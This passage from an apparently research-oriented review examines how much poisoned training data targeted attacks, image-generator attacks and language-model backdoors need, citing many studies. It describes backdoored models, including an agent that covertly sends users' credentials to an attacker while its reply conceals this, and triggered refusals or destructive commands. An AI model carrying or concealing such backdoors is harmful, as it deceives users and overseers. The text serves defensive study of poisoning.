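If a group is easy to attack because the model is flexible, larger models should be more susceptible. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested this in 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, online comments and photographs of celebrities. They flipped the labels of existing examples instead of adding new ones, so a ratio of two poisoned examples to one clean one means that two-thirds of the group had wrong labels.

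At that ratio, damage to the attacked groups was 89% higher in the largest models than in the smallest for census records, 45% higher for comments and 22% higher for photographs. At a ratio of one to one, the gaps were 82%, 27% and zero. Gupta and colleagues observed the mechanism in a small artificial dataset, where the poison barely moved the boundary of a logistic regression but a network with two layers of 300 nodes bent its boundary around the poisoned group. They suggest that larger models are more vulnerable because they memorise more of the rare training examples.

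Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. The smallest version of BERT lost 2 points of accuracy on a group of 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists, while a medium-sized version lost 82. Small and large models lost almost the same amount of accuracy on the largest groups. On the smallest groups, accuracy fell by an average of only 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs.

Jagielski and colleagues found the 29 faces by clustering, whereas Gupta and colleagues grouped people by annotations such as hair colour and age, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A network may not process people with the same hair colour similarly, in which case a few wrong labels for some of them don't affect its predictions for the rest. An attacker who wants to target a particular kind of person or subject may therefore need more poisoned data than one who will accept any vulnerable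 cluster.

The largest models in these experiments, such as DistilBERT and ResNet-101, are tiny by today's standards, and the effect on photographs was weak, so the trend may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

### Medical falsehoods in language models

An attacker can target one topic in a language model's training text, which has no labels to flip, by adding false statements about that topic. Alber and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper by training language models on text that contained medical misinformation. *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that the 60 medical topics they looked at had an average of well over 200,000 mentions each. Replacing even 0.5% of those mentions would be a lot of work, so they used vaccines to look for the smallest amount of misinformation that still had an effect.

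When vaccine misinformation made up 0.01% of the training data, more than 10% of the model's answers contained false information. At 0.001%, more than 7% were still harmful. Some of those harmful answers may not be due to the poison, since a model trained on ordinary web text can also give them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8% at 0.001%, and that poisoning did not lower the model's scores on standard language benchmarks.

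According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, 0.001% of the 100 billion training tokens was one million tokens, or about 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate. The experiment didn't address how an attacker would get those articles into a developer's training set.

Alber and colleagues varied the share of poisoned text and used that share to estimate the cost of attacking a larger model. For Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta trained on two trillion tokens, they estimated that an attack would take 40,000 articles and cost under 100 dollars. This is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text. The estimate is reasonable if accurate writing about vaccines grows in proportion to the dataset, but the experiments don't show whether 2,000 articles would have been enough for the larger model too. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents don't resolve this, because a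 false claim about vaccines competes with a great deal of accurate text, unlike an odd trigger phrase, which has hardly any clean text competing with it.

Catching the misinformation before training would be difficult. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review, describes expert screening of whole training sets as prohibitively expensive. Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers against a database of medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but nearly a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless.

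### Single concepts in image generators

Image generators provide the clearest measurement of how the amount of poisoned data an attack needs depends on the competing clean data. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack meant to make a single word produce the wrong picture, such as a cat when the user asks for a dog. The method is intended for artists and publishers who want to discourage AI companies from training on their work without permission.

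LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset, has about 600 million captioned images. Only about 0.1% of them are associated with the word "dog", and more than 92% of the nouns in the captions are each associated with less than 0.04%, or fewer than 240,000 images. An attacker who wants to corrupt what a model learns about the word "dog" can mostly ignore the rest of the dataset, except for images of closely related things such as puppies and wolves.

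Shan and colleagues attacked 121 objects and art styles, one at a time, in four image generators. They trained one of the generators from scratch on a million images, including an average of 2,260 clean images related to each object or style. A crude version of the attack paired pictures of cats with captions about dogs. With 500 poisoned images, 77% of the generated pictures were wrong, and with 1,000, 92% were wrong.

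Nightshade is a clean-label version. A poisoned picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but small changes make the model's internal representation of it resemble that of a cat. The poisoned images all push the model in the same direction, whereas ordinary dog pictures vary so much that their effects partly cancel out. Across the four models, roughly 70% to 80% of the generated pictures were wrong with 50 poisoned images, and more than 84% were wrong with 200.

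The researchers then added more clean images related to a concept, and the number of poisoned images needed for 90% success rose in proportion. On average, the attacker needed about 2% as many poisoned images as there were related clean ones. At that rate, a concept with 5,000 related clean images would take about 100 poisoned ones, and a concept with 50,000 would take about 1,000. The amount of unrelated data did not change the number needed.

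The paper's best-known result is that fewer than 100 poisoned images can control what Stable Diffusion XL draws for a prompt. That model and the two other pretrained models had already learned from an average of 986,000 clean images per concept, and 2% of that would be almost 20,000. The attack needed far fewer because the researchers poisoned an update, in which the model learned from only 100,000 new images. If "dog" was as common in those images as in LAION-Aesthetic, about 100 of them showed dogs, so 100 poisoned images would have equaled the number of clean ones. If the 2% rule held for a full training run on 600 million images, an attack on "dog" would need about 12,000 poisoned images, though this goes far beyond the range that Shan and colleagues tested.

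An attack on an update can still persist through later training on clean data. After Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on 500 poisoned images and then on another 200,000 clean images, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

Poison aimed at one word also affects words with similar meanings. With 200 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on words very close in meaning to the target, 79% on words somewhat further away, and 5% on unrelated words, which is no higher than a clean model's error rate. This would be a drawback for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but it helps an artist, because the developer can't avoid the attack by replacing "dog" with "puppy" in users' prompts.

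Attacks on enough separate words eventually ruin the whole model. Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 images each. A score for how well the model's pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, close to the 0.20 that random noise scores. The attack used 25,000 poisoned images alongside 100,000 clean ones, so damaging the model's output across the board again required a lot of poisoned data, even though each word required little.

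## What does it cost to make a model wrong about one chosen input?

An attacker who wants a model to be wrong about one input has very little clean data to outweigh, because that input usually isn't in the training set and only similar examples affect the model's answer. The number of poisoned examples needed depends mainly on whether anyone checks the labels. Carlini and Terzis needed three images in three million for a 40% chance of success, but those images had false captions that nobody reviewed. When the labels have to look right and the developer trains the whole network from scratch, published attacks have usually needed several hundred images, and many failed when the developer's training differed from what the attacker had prepared for.

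### Poison with correct labels

An attacker who controlled the labels could add the target image with the wrong label, and the network would memorise it. A clean-label attacker has to get the same effect from images whose labels look correct. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found three increasingly effective ways to do this.

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced feature collision. The last layer of an image network receives a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers compute from the pixels, and it separates the classes by drawing a boundary between their features. Two images that look different to a person can have nearly the same features. For example, the attacker alters a picture of a dog slightly so that its features nearly match those of a particular fish, but a reviewer still sees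 a dog. When the developer trains the last layer, the boundary shifts to put the altered dog on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too.

Attacks on one chosen input work best in transfer learning, where the developer takes a network already trained on other images and retrains only its last layer. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a network trained this way to tell dogs from fish. A single poisoned image was enough for each of the 1,099 targets, and average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2%. But the task favoured the attacker, because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

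A single poisoned image no longer worked when the developer retrained all the layers, because the early layers changed until the image had the features of its labelled class again, while the target's features stayed the same. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisoned images, each made from a different picture and containing a faint trace of the target. These made the network mistake a chosen bird for a dog about 60% of the time.

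*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) replaced feature collision with a simulation of the developer's training. The attacker runs training two steps ahead, measures how the poison affects the model's answer on the target, and adjusts the poison. The developer's network will start from random weights that the attacker can't know, and poison tuned to one network often works poorly on another, so MetaPoison averages over 24 networks at different stages of training. It was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test.

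The third method, gradient matching, comes from Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*. If the target $x_t$ were in the training set with the wrong label $y'$, it would pull the parameters in a certain direction. The attacker alters $k$ correctly labelled images so that their average pull is as close as possible to that direction:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t, y') \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

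Here $\delta_i$ is the small change to image $x_i$, and $y_i$ is its correct label. As long as the two directions agree, a training step that fits the poisoned images also makes the wrong answer on the target more likely. In practice, the attacker matches the directions for only one trained network, but Geiping and colleagues found that the directions stayed partly aligned throughout the training of a new one. Poisoning ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, took them less than four hours on a graphics processor, and they estimated that MetaPoison would have taken more than 500 days.

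| Attack | What the developer trains | Poison count | Poisoned fraction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Last layer, dogs and fish | 1 | 0.06% | 100% |
| Feature collision | All layers of a pretrained network, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | about 60% |
| MetaPoison | All layers of a pretrained network, CIFAR-10 | about 25 | 0.05% | 100% |
| MetaPoison | Network from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 40% to 90% |
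| Gradient matching | Network from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 90% |
| Gradient matching | Network from scratch, ImageNet | about 640 | 0.05% | 80% |

The percentages make attacks on networks trained from scratch look easier than they are. The poisoned images usually all come from the class the attacker wants the model to predict. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 500 poisoned images are a tenth of the class. On ImageNet, 0.05% of the dataset is about half of an average class. When Huang and colleagues spread the poison over all ten CIFAR-10 classes instead, they altered 10% of the dataset and succeeded 40% to 50% of the time.

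### How fragile the early attacks were

Each research group had chosen its own network, training method and dataset size to test its attack, often on a single pair of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced the attacks in settings close to the originals, then changed one thing at a time. They generally ran 100 trials per setting, with randomly chosen targets. The table shows the results for feature collision and convex polytope, a 2019 attack that surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images.

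| Setting | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original experiment | 92% | 88% |
| ResNet-18 as the developer's network | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Data augmentation and normalisation, Adam | 42% | 37% |
| Data augmentation and normalisation, SGD | 51% | 12% |
| Pixel values changed by at most 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Different network from the attacker's | 4% | 16% |
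| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that models are much harder to poison when trained with SGD, which, like Adam, is a common optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into training steps). This is true for the convex polytope attack. But feature collision did slightly better with SGD than with Adam once the training images were augmented (randomly cropped and mirrored) and normalised (their pixel values rescaled), so the change in the data explains most of feature collision's decline.

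The two attacks also failed for different reasons. Feature collision depended on large changes to the images and on one old type of network. Convex polytope still worked with a tight limit on pixel changes and with a different pretraining dataset, but rarely worked on an unfamiliar network. With 1% of the images poisoned, increasing the dataset from 500 to 50,000 images lowered convex polytope's success rate from 100% to 26% but raised feature collision's from 46% to 78%.

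Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark for comparing attacks, in which every attack faces the same pixel limit and the same randomly drawn targets, and the attacker receives one network to prepare against. In the transfer-learning test, the developer takes a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, and trains its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. Feature collision succeeded 22% of the time when the developer used the same network as the attacker and 7% with a different one. The figures for convex polytope were 33% and 7%. When the developer trained from scratch, with 500 poisoned images, each attack succeeded less than 2% of the time.

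### What later attacks recovered

Those low figures are for attacks from 2018 and 2019. The benchmark also included bullseye polytope, a 2020 refinement of convex polytope. In transfer learning, the newer attack succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the network, but only 8.5% of the time when the attacker did not.

Gradient matching made the largest gains in training from scratch. In Geiping and colleagues' own run of the benchmark, poison prepared on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that type of network, 36% on a second type and 8% on a third. When they prepared the poison on two networks of each type, the rates were 49%, 38% and 35%. Much of the weakness against other types therefore came from preparing the poison on only one network. In a test with a looser limit on pixel changes, data augmentation cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but accounting for random cropping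 and mirroring when preparing the poison raised it back to 91%.

A commercial service is a harder test because the attacker knows almost nothing about how it trains its models. Huang and colleagues uploaded poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains image classifiers on customers' data. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, just over 15% of attempts succeeded. Geiping and colleagues used a poisoned ImageNet and produced the intended wrong label in one of five runs. Both attacks sometimes worked on a system the attacker knew little about, but neither was reliable.

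In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) trace this fragility to the many networks that the same poisoned dataset can produce, depending on the random starting weights, the optimiser and the network's design. Most attacks are designed for only one of these networks. He, Xu and colleagues instead design the poison to work even on the least favourable of a range of similar networks, and they report that this improves existing attacks when the developer's training differs from the attacker's.

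An attacker can also reduce the number of poisoned images needed by choosing better images to start from. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, note that gradient matching needs several hundred images to cause one error reliably on CIFAR-10, even with fairly large pixel changes. They used an image generator to produce starting images that were already close to effective poison, rather than altering randomly chosen photographs. They report much higher success rates with far fewer poisoned images, including on networks unknown to the attacker.

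Researchers still test defences mainly against the older attacks. For example, *SAGE* (2026) tests its method for cleaning poisoned training data against feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching. A defence that stops all three could still miss an attack that needs less poison.

### Easy and hard targets

Most papers report an average over randomly chosen targets, which hides large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to try to make models misclassify 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes as each of the nine other classes. They poisoned 1% of the training data and did eight training runs for each combination of photograph and wrong label. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 combinations succeeded in every run, and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40%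 of runs.

Shafahi and colleagues had already seen a smaller difference of this kind. Their feature collision attack succeeded on 70% of the planes that the clean network was least confident about, compared with 53% of random ones. Xu and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict the difference without running an attack. Their main one is ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA, the share of the time that a clean model gets the target right over the course of training:

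$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f_{m,n}(x_t) = y_t]$$

Here $f_{m,n}$ is the model after the $n$th pass through the data in the $m$th training run, and $y_t$ is the target's true label. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 training runs of 40 passes each. An EPA close to 1 means the model learns the right answer early and keeps it in nearly every run. A low EPA means the model's answer keeps changing or is usually wrong.

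Among the planes, gradient matching succeeded 94% of the time on the 50 targets with the lowest EPA and 47% on the 50 with the highest. The success rate was 22% for one car photograph with an EPA of 0.9988 and 90% for another with an EPA of 0.68. The model's confidence at the end of training does not predict these differences. In one comparison, the model's average confidence was at least 99.8% for both groups of planes, yet the attack succeeded on 47% of the high-EPA group and 91% of the lower-EPA group.

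Part of the gap may not be due to the poison. For 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and wrong label, the clean model already gave the label the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues describe removing these cases from a later analysis, but not from the comparison of planes, so some of the 94% may be errors that would have happened without the poison. Their transfer-learning experiments avoid most of this problem because they used only targets that the clean model classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye polytope still succeeded on 95% of the low-EPA targets and 50% of the high-EPA ones, while feature collision succeeded on 28% and 1%.

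EPA is much less informative for ordinary targets than for the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between EPA and success was −0.51 for bullseye polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching, which is too weak to predict much about a single target. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, the targets with the lowest EPA were the hardest for gradient matching to poison. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned too little for changes in its answers to be informative.

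The choice of wrong label also matters. For images of planes, the average success rate ranged from 57% to 74% depending on the wrong label. To predict which labels would be easier, Xu and colleagues measured how far they had to move a clean model's parameters in a single step before the model gave the target the wrong label. In eight of the ten classes, the easiest wrong label required a smaller step than the hardest one.

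They also calculated the minimum poison needed to reach the altered parameters, using the threshold Lu and colleagues had derived for indiscriminate attacks. The averages for the easiest and hardest wrong labels ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.0034 of the clean data, or roughly 20 to 170 poisoned images for 50,000 clean ones. On the same dataset, the proven minimum for Lu and colleagues' ResNet-18 with low overall accuracy was about 0.33. By this measure, making a model wrong about one input takes at most about a hundredth as much poison as making it inaccurate overall. Both minimums are lower limits for reaching particular parameters, so a real attack may need more.

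Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers report success on the hardest targets, since an attack that works only on easy ones is weak. But the easiest targets matter more to a developer who wants to know how exposed a model is.

### One target or a backdoor

Comparisons between attack goals usually mix different models and datasets, but Carlini and Terzis tested a targeted attack and a backdoor on the same kind of model. They trained versions of CLIP on three million captioned images from the web. CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar internal representations, and can then classify a new image by finding the best-fitting description.

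The targeted attack paired the chosen image with captions that described something else. Three such pairs were enough for a 40% success rate, even though the model chose among 1,000 labels. The backdoor attack needed about 300 poisoned images, a hundred times as many, to reach a 50% success rate.

*Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), which proposes a defence for CLIP, explains that every poisoned pair in a targeted attack contains the same image, while backdoor poison consists of random images that share only the trigger, here a small patch. This probably explains much of the difference in how much poisoned data the two attacks need. A model can memorise one image, but for a backdoor it has to learn that the patch outweighs everything else in an image.

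The targeted attack needed only three poisoned images, compared with 300 for the backdoor. But it caused an error on just one picture, which the attacker had to have in advance, while the backdoor caused errors on any picture that the attacker could add the patch to. An attacker who used the backdoor on more than about a hundred pictures would therefore have needed fewer poisoned images per error than with the targeted attack. An attacker who can't alter the input at test time can't use a backdoor.

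The comparison also doesn't show that a targeted attack always needs about three images. Carlini and Terzis repeated the attack on a dataset of 15 million images, where it succeeded 20% of the time with 15 poisoned images. They considered this not much harder, but the success rate was half the earlier one, with five times as many poisoned images. If each rate comes from 32 models, the attack succeeded on about 13 models before and six here, so some of the difference could be chance.

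Label checking affected the amount of poisoned data needed at least as much as the attacker's goal did. Carlini and Terzis could use the target image itself because nobody reviews captions collected from the web. Gradient matching used correct labels and needed 500 images in a dataset one-sixtieth the size. Ranking goals by the amount of poisoned data they need is therefore only meaningful if the attacker has the same control over labels in each case.

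### A small budget is not a reliable attack

When an attack fails, adding more poison doesn't always help. Xu and colleagues varied the amount of poison for the ten easiest and ten hardest targets in CIFAR-10. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or 50 images, gradient matching succeeded on the easy targets 70% of the time. On the hard targets, it needed 750 images, 15 times as many, to reach the same rate. Increasing the number from 1,000 to 2,500 brought no improvement, as the success rate went from 78% to 73%.

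Knowing the developer's model can matter more to an attacker than the number of poisoned images. In the transfer-learning benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues raised the number used in feature collision from 25 to 250. The attack's success rate rose from 22% to 93% when the attacker knew the developer's network, but only from 7% to 17% when the attacker did not. When the attacker prepared the 250 images against several networks, the attack succeeded 69% of the time on networks the attacker had not seen.

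An attacker usually can't test the poison on the developer's model before training, and may not get a second attempt. A 40% chance of success is poor for a smuggler who needs a scanner to pass one particular suitcase, but much better for an attacker with many acceptable targets. If three poisoned images have a 40% chance of causing an error on one target, and the outcomes for different targets are independent, 30 images split evenly across ten targets have a 99% chance of causing at least one error.

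## Does a backdoor need a fixed number of examples or a fixed share of the data?

Two 2017 papers, *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg and another by Chen and colleagues, showed that poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in a neural network. Much of the later work stated the amount of data an attacker could poison as a percentage of the total. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still does this, testing a BadNets-style backdoor with 5%, 10% and 20% of the data poisoned.

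Most experiments since 2025 have found that simple backdoors in language models don't require poisoning a fixed share of the training data. In the largest set of pretraining runs, 250 poisoned documents were enough whether a model trained on 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. Clean data still matters, because in some experiments it stopped a backdoor and in others the backdoor didn't work without it.

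### Pretraining runs from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The larger models therefore trained on more clean text, as they would in practice. The two smaller sizes also trained on half and double the usual amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and dataset size, the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and they repeated every setting with three random seeds.

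The attack trained the model to produce gibberish when it saw a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of outputs. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means each token was about as hard to guess as a random pick from 50 options. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since the text was then noticeably degraded.

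With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250, it worked at every size:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | When the backdoor appeared | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 75% of the way through | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 45% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55% to 60% | 400 to 500 |
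| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55% to 60% | 400 to 500 |

With 500 documents, the differences between model sizes nearly disappeared. All four models began to produce gibberish about a quarter of the way through training, and the final rise in perplexity was between 355 and 460.

In most runs, the backdoor appeared after the model had seen somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents, which helps explain why the runs with only 100 failed. By that point, a model in the 250-document runs had read about twice as much clean text as the same model in the 500-document runs, but the extra clean text made little difference. The smallest model needed the most poisoned documents, roughly 150 to 250.

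In the comparison across sizes, larger models were also trained on more clean text. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out a real dilution effect. The runs with half and double the usual amount of text address this weakness. At both 600 million and 2 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in all three datasets. This is the study's best evidence that clean text does little to dilute the poison, but it covers only a fourfold range in the amount of text.

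Souly and colleagues call the number of documents needed "near-constant", which leaves some room for growth. Since 100 documents failed and 250 worked at every size, the number needed could have risen by up to 2.5 times while the dataset grew almost 22 times. That rules out a fixed share, which would have required 22 times as many documents, and growth with the square root of the dataset, which would have required almost five times as many. These two counts alone can't rule out growth with the fourth root, which would have required only about 2.2 times as many. The training curves make it less likely, since the number of documents seen before the backdoor appeared did not rise steadily with size.

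### Changing the share within one model

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies of it saved at many stages of training. They resumed training from the halfway point for up to 300 steps and planted the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%.

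The attack success rate was measured repeatedly during each run. After the same number of poisoned examples, the rates were similar across all the poison shares tested. A run with 1% poison has to process five times as much data as a run with 5% to reach that number, so its success rate should have been lower if clean data diluted the poison.

How the poison was spread over training steps did matter. Each step used a batch of 1,024 text sequences, and the researchers varied how often a poisoned batch came up and how much of it was poison (10%, 25% or 50%). Making poisoned batches less frequent did not change the number of poisoned examples needed, but putting more poison in each one increased it. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Putting ten poisoned examples in one batch produces only one such update, instead of the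 ten produced by spreading them over separate batches.

An extreme version of this test used batches that were entirely poison. The attack reached a high success rate after about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples. That is far more than the 250 documents in the other experiment, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the behaviours differed and these runs used the very low learning rate from the end of Pythia's training. About four batches were enough whether Pythia had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches, so earlier clean data offered no protection either. Souly and colleagues expect batch density to matter little in a real attack, where poison would be spread thinly.

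Clean data has more effect when it comes after the poison. When the researchers stopped adding poison and pretrained on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack's success rate slowly fell. Three backdoors that started near 100% faded at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been mixed in, and the one that fell fastest at first did not end up the weakest. In the runs from scratch, the training data included poisoned documents until the end, so the backdoor had little time to fade.

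### The fitted curves

Souly and colleagues also looked for equations that predict the attack success rate (ASR) from the poison count $k$ and the dataset size $n$. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of simple operations and keeps those that fit. For their fine-tuning runs on Llama 3.1 8B, which used between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, it produced

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

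As $k$ grows, $0.86^k$ shrinks towards zero, so $n$ soon has almost no influence. According to this equation, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$, so slowly that it could easily be mistaken for a constant.

The equation for Pythia doesn't contain $n$:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.0047^{\,0.37^{k}}$$

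It gives a success rate of about 90% at $k = 4$. Four poisoned examples were far too few in all the Pythia runs, so $k$ here evidently counts fully poisoned batches.

These equations only summarize the data. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions behave alike over the tested range, and that a small change in the data or in the permitted operations can produce a different equation. The Llama equation also can't give a success rate above 86%, although one of the fine-tuned models reached 96%. Neither equation is a reliable way to predict the poison needed for a dataset of trillions of tokens.

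### A higher threshold for a tool-using agent

Other behaviours can need far more examples and still show a similar pattern. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. When the date in its instructions falls in 2026, the backdoored agent does the requested task but also sends the user's credentials to the attacker, and its reply mentions only the task.

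In 161 training runs, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, however much clean data the run used, and 750 poisoned examples failed even when they made up 49% of the training set. Runs often installed the backdoor once they had about 1,000 poisoned examples.

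Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share of the data does not, but their evidence supports the claim about number better than the claim about share. When they grouped the runs by poisoned fraction, the backdoor installed in none of the 18 runs below 15%, in 22 of 48 between 25% and 35%, and in all four above 65%. The success rate otherwise rose with the share, except for a dip to 6 of 17 runs between 35% and 45%, which could be chance. Because the largest clean dataset was only four times the size of the smallest, and no run below 15% succeeded, these runs can't show whether 1,000 poisoned examples would still be enough among 100,000 clean ones.

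The amount of training also differed between runs. Every run went through its data twice in batches of 32, so 750 poisoned and 795 clean examples gave about 97 updates, while 1,000 poisoned and 3,181 clean ones gave about 261. If a backdoor needs a certain number of updates, as Souly and colleagues suggest, the small datasets put the attacker at a disadvantage by shortening training, apart from any effect of the poison count.

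The threshold isn't sharp either. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have used them to tell which runs had learned the backdoor.

### When clean data helps the attacker

The same sweep showed that clean examples teach the model when not to perform the planted behaviour. The table covers the 63 runs that installed the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues counted a backdoor as hidden if the agent sent credentials on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. The rows cover different numbers of runs, so the second column is not a success rate.

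| Clean examples | Runs with the backdoor installed | Runs in which it stayed hidden | Median rate of misbehaviour without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

The backdoor stayed hidden in 31 of 36 runs when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, but in only 7 of 27 when they did. An agent that steals credentials on most requests is easy to catch, so the attacker needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor and at least as many clean ones to conceal it. A developer's dataset would normally already contain those clean examples.

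Clean data can even determine whether the model learns the behaviour at all. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told one copy of a language model to answer everything in German, then had it write lists of numbers. They fine-tuned another copy on 5,000 of these lists, each in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had found that a model can pick up traits from such data if it started out identical to the model that wrote it. After training on these lists alone, the second copy never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, it answered 72% of questions from Michael in German and none from anyone else.

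More training doesn't explain the change. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for just as many steps had no effect, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German at most 4% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the success rate peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every training example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael), nothing in the data shows which of the two goes with German, and training tends to link German to the task. Clean examples contain the task without German, so the trigger becomes the better predictor of German.

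They found the same effect without number lists or a second model. Five hundred images of handwritten digits, mislabelled as 7 and marked with a white patch, made a small classifier label 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary, and the clean data had to resemble the poison. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. The result also depended on the model. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, Google's Gemma model answered in German 74% of the time in one run. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, however, ordinary web text provided plenty of contrast from the start, which may be partly why adding more of it changed so little.

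### When clean data stops the attack

*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that a backdoor needs a fixed number of examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 or 200 clean examples plus a few poisoned ones chosen by their own search method. A backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests used four poisoned examples and worked 72% of the time, one that made it output a destructive command used five and worked 92% of the time, and one that made it agree to harmful requests used two and worked 74% of the time. When the researchers doubled the clean data and kept the same poison, all three success rates fell to zero.

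That happened under full-batch training, in which every update averages over the whole dataset. When the researchers switched to mini-batches of 32 examples, as developers normally would, the attacks still partly worked after the doubling. Success rates varied a lot between random seeds and reached 71% in some runs.

Much of the difference probably comes from how much of each update the poisoned examples make up. In a full batch, four poisoned examples among 200 clean ones make up about 2% of every update, and doubling the clean data reduces this to about 1%. In a mini-batch of 32, one poisoned example makes up about 3% of the update, however large the dataset is. Adding clean data creates more batches without poison but doesn't dilute the poisoned ones. The poisoned share therefore matters in full-batch training, while in mini-batch training the result depends more on the number of poisoned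 examples.

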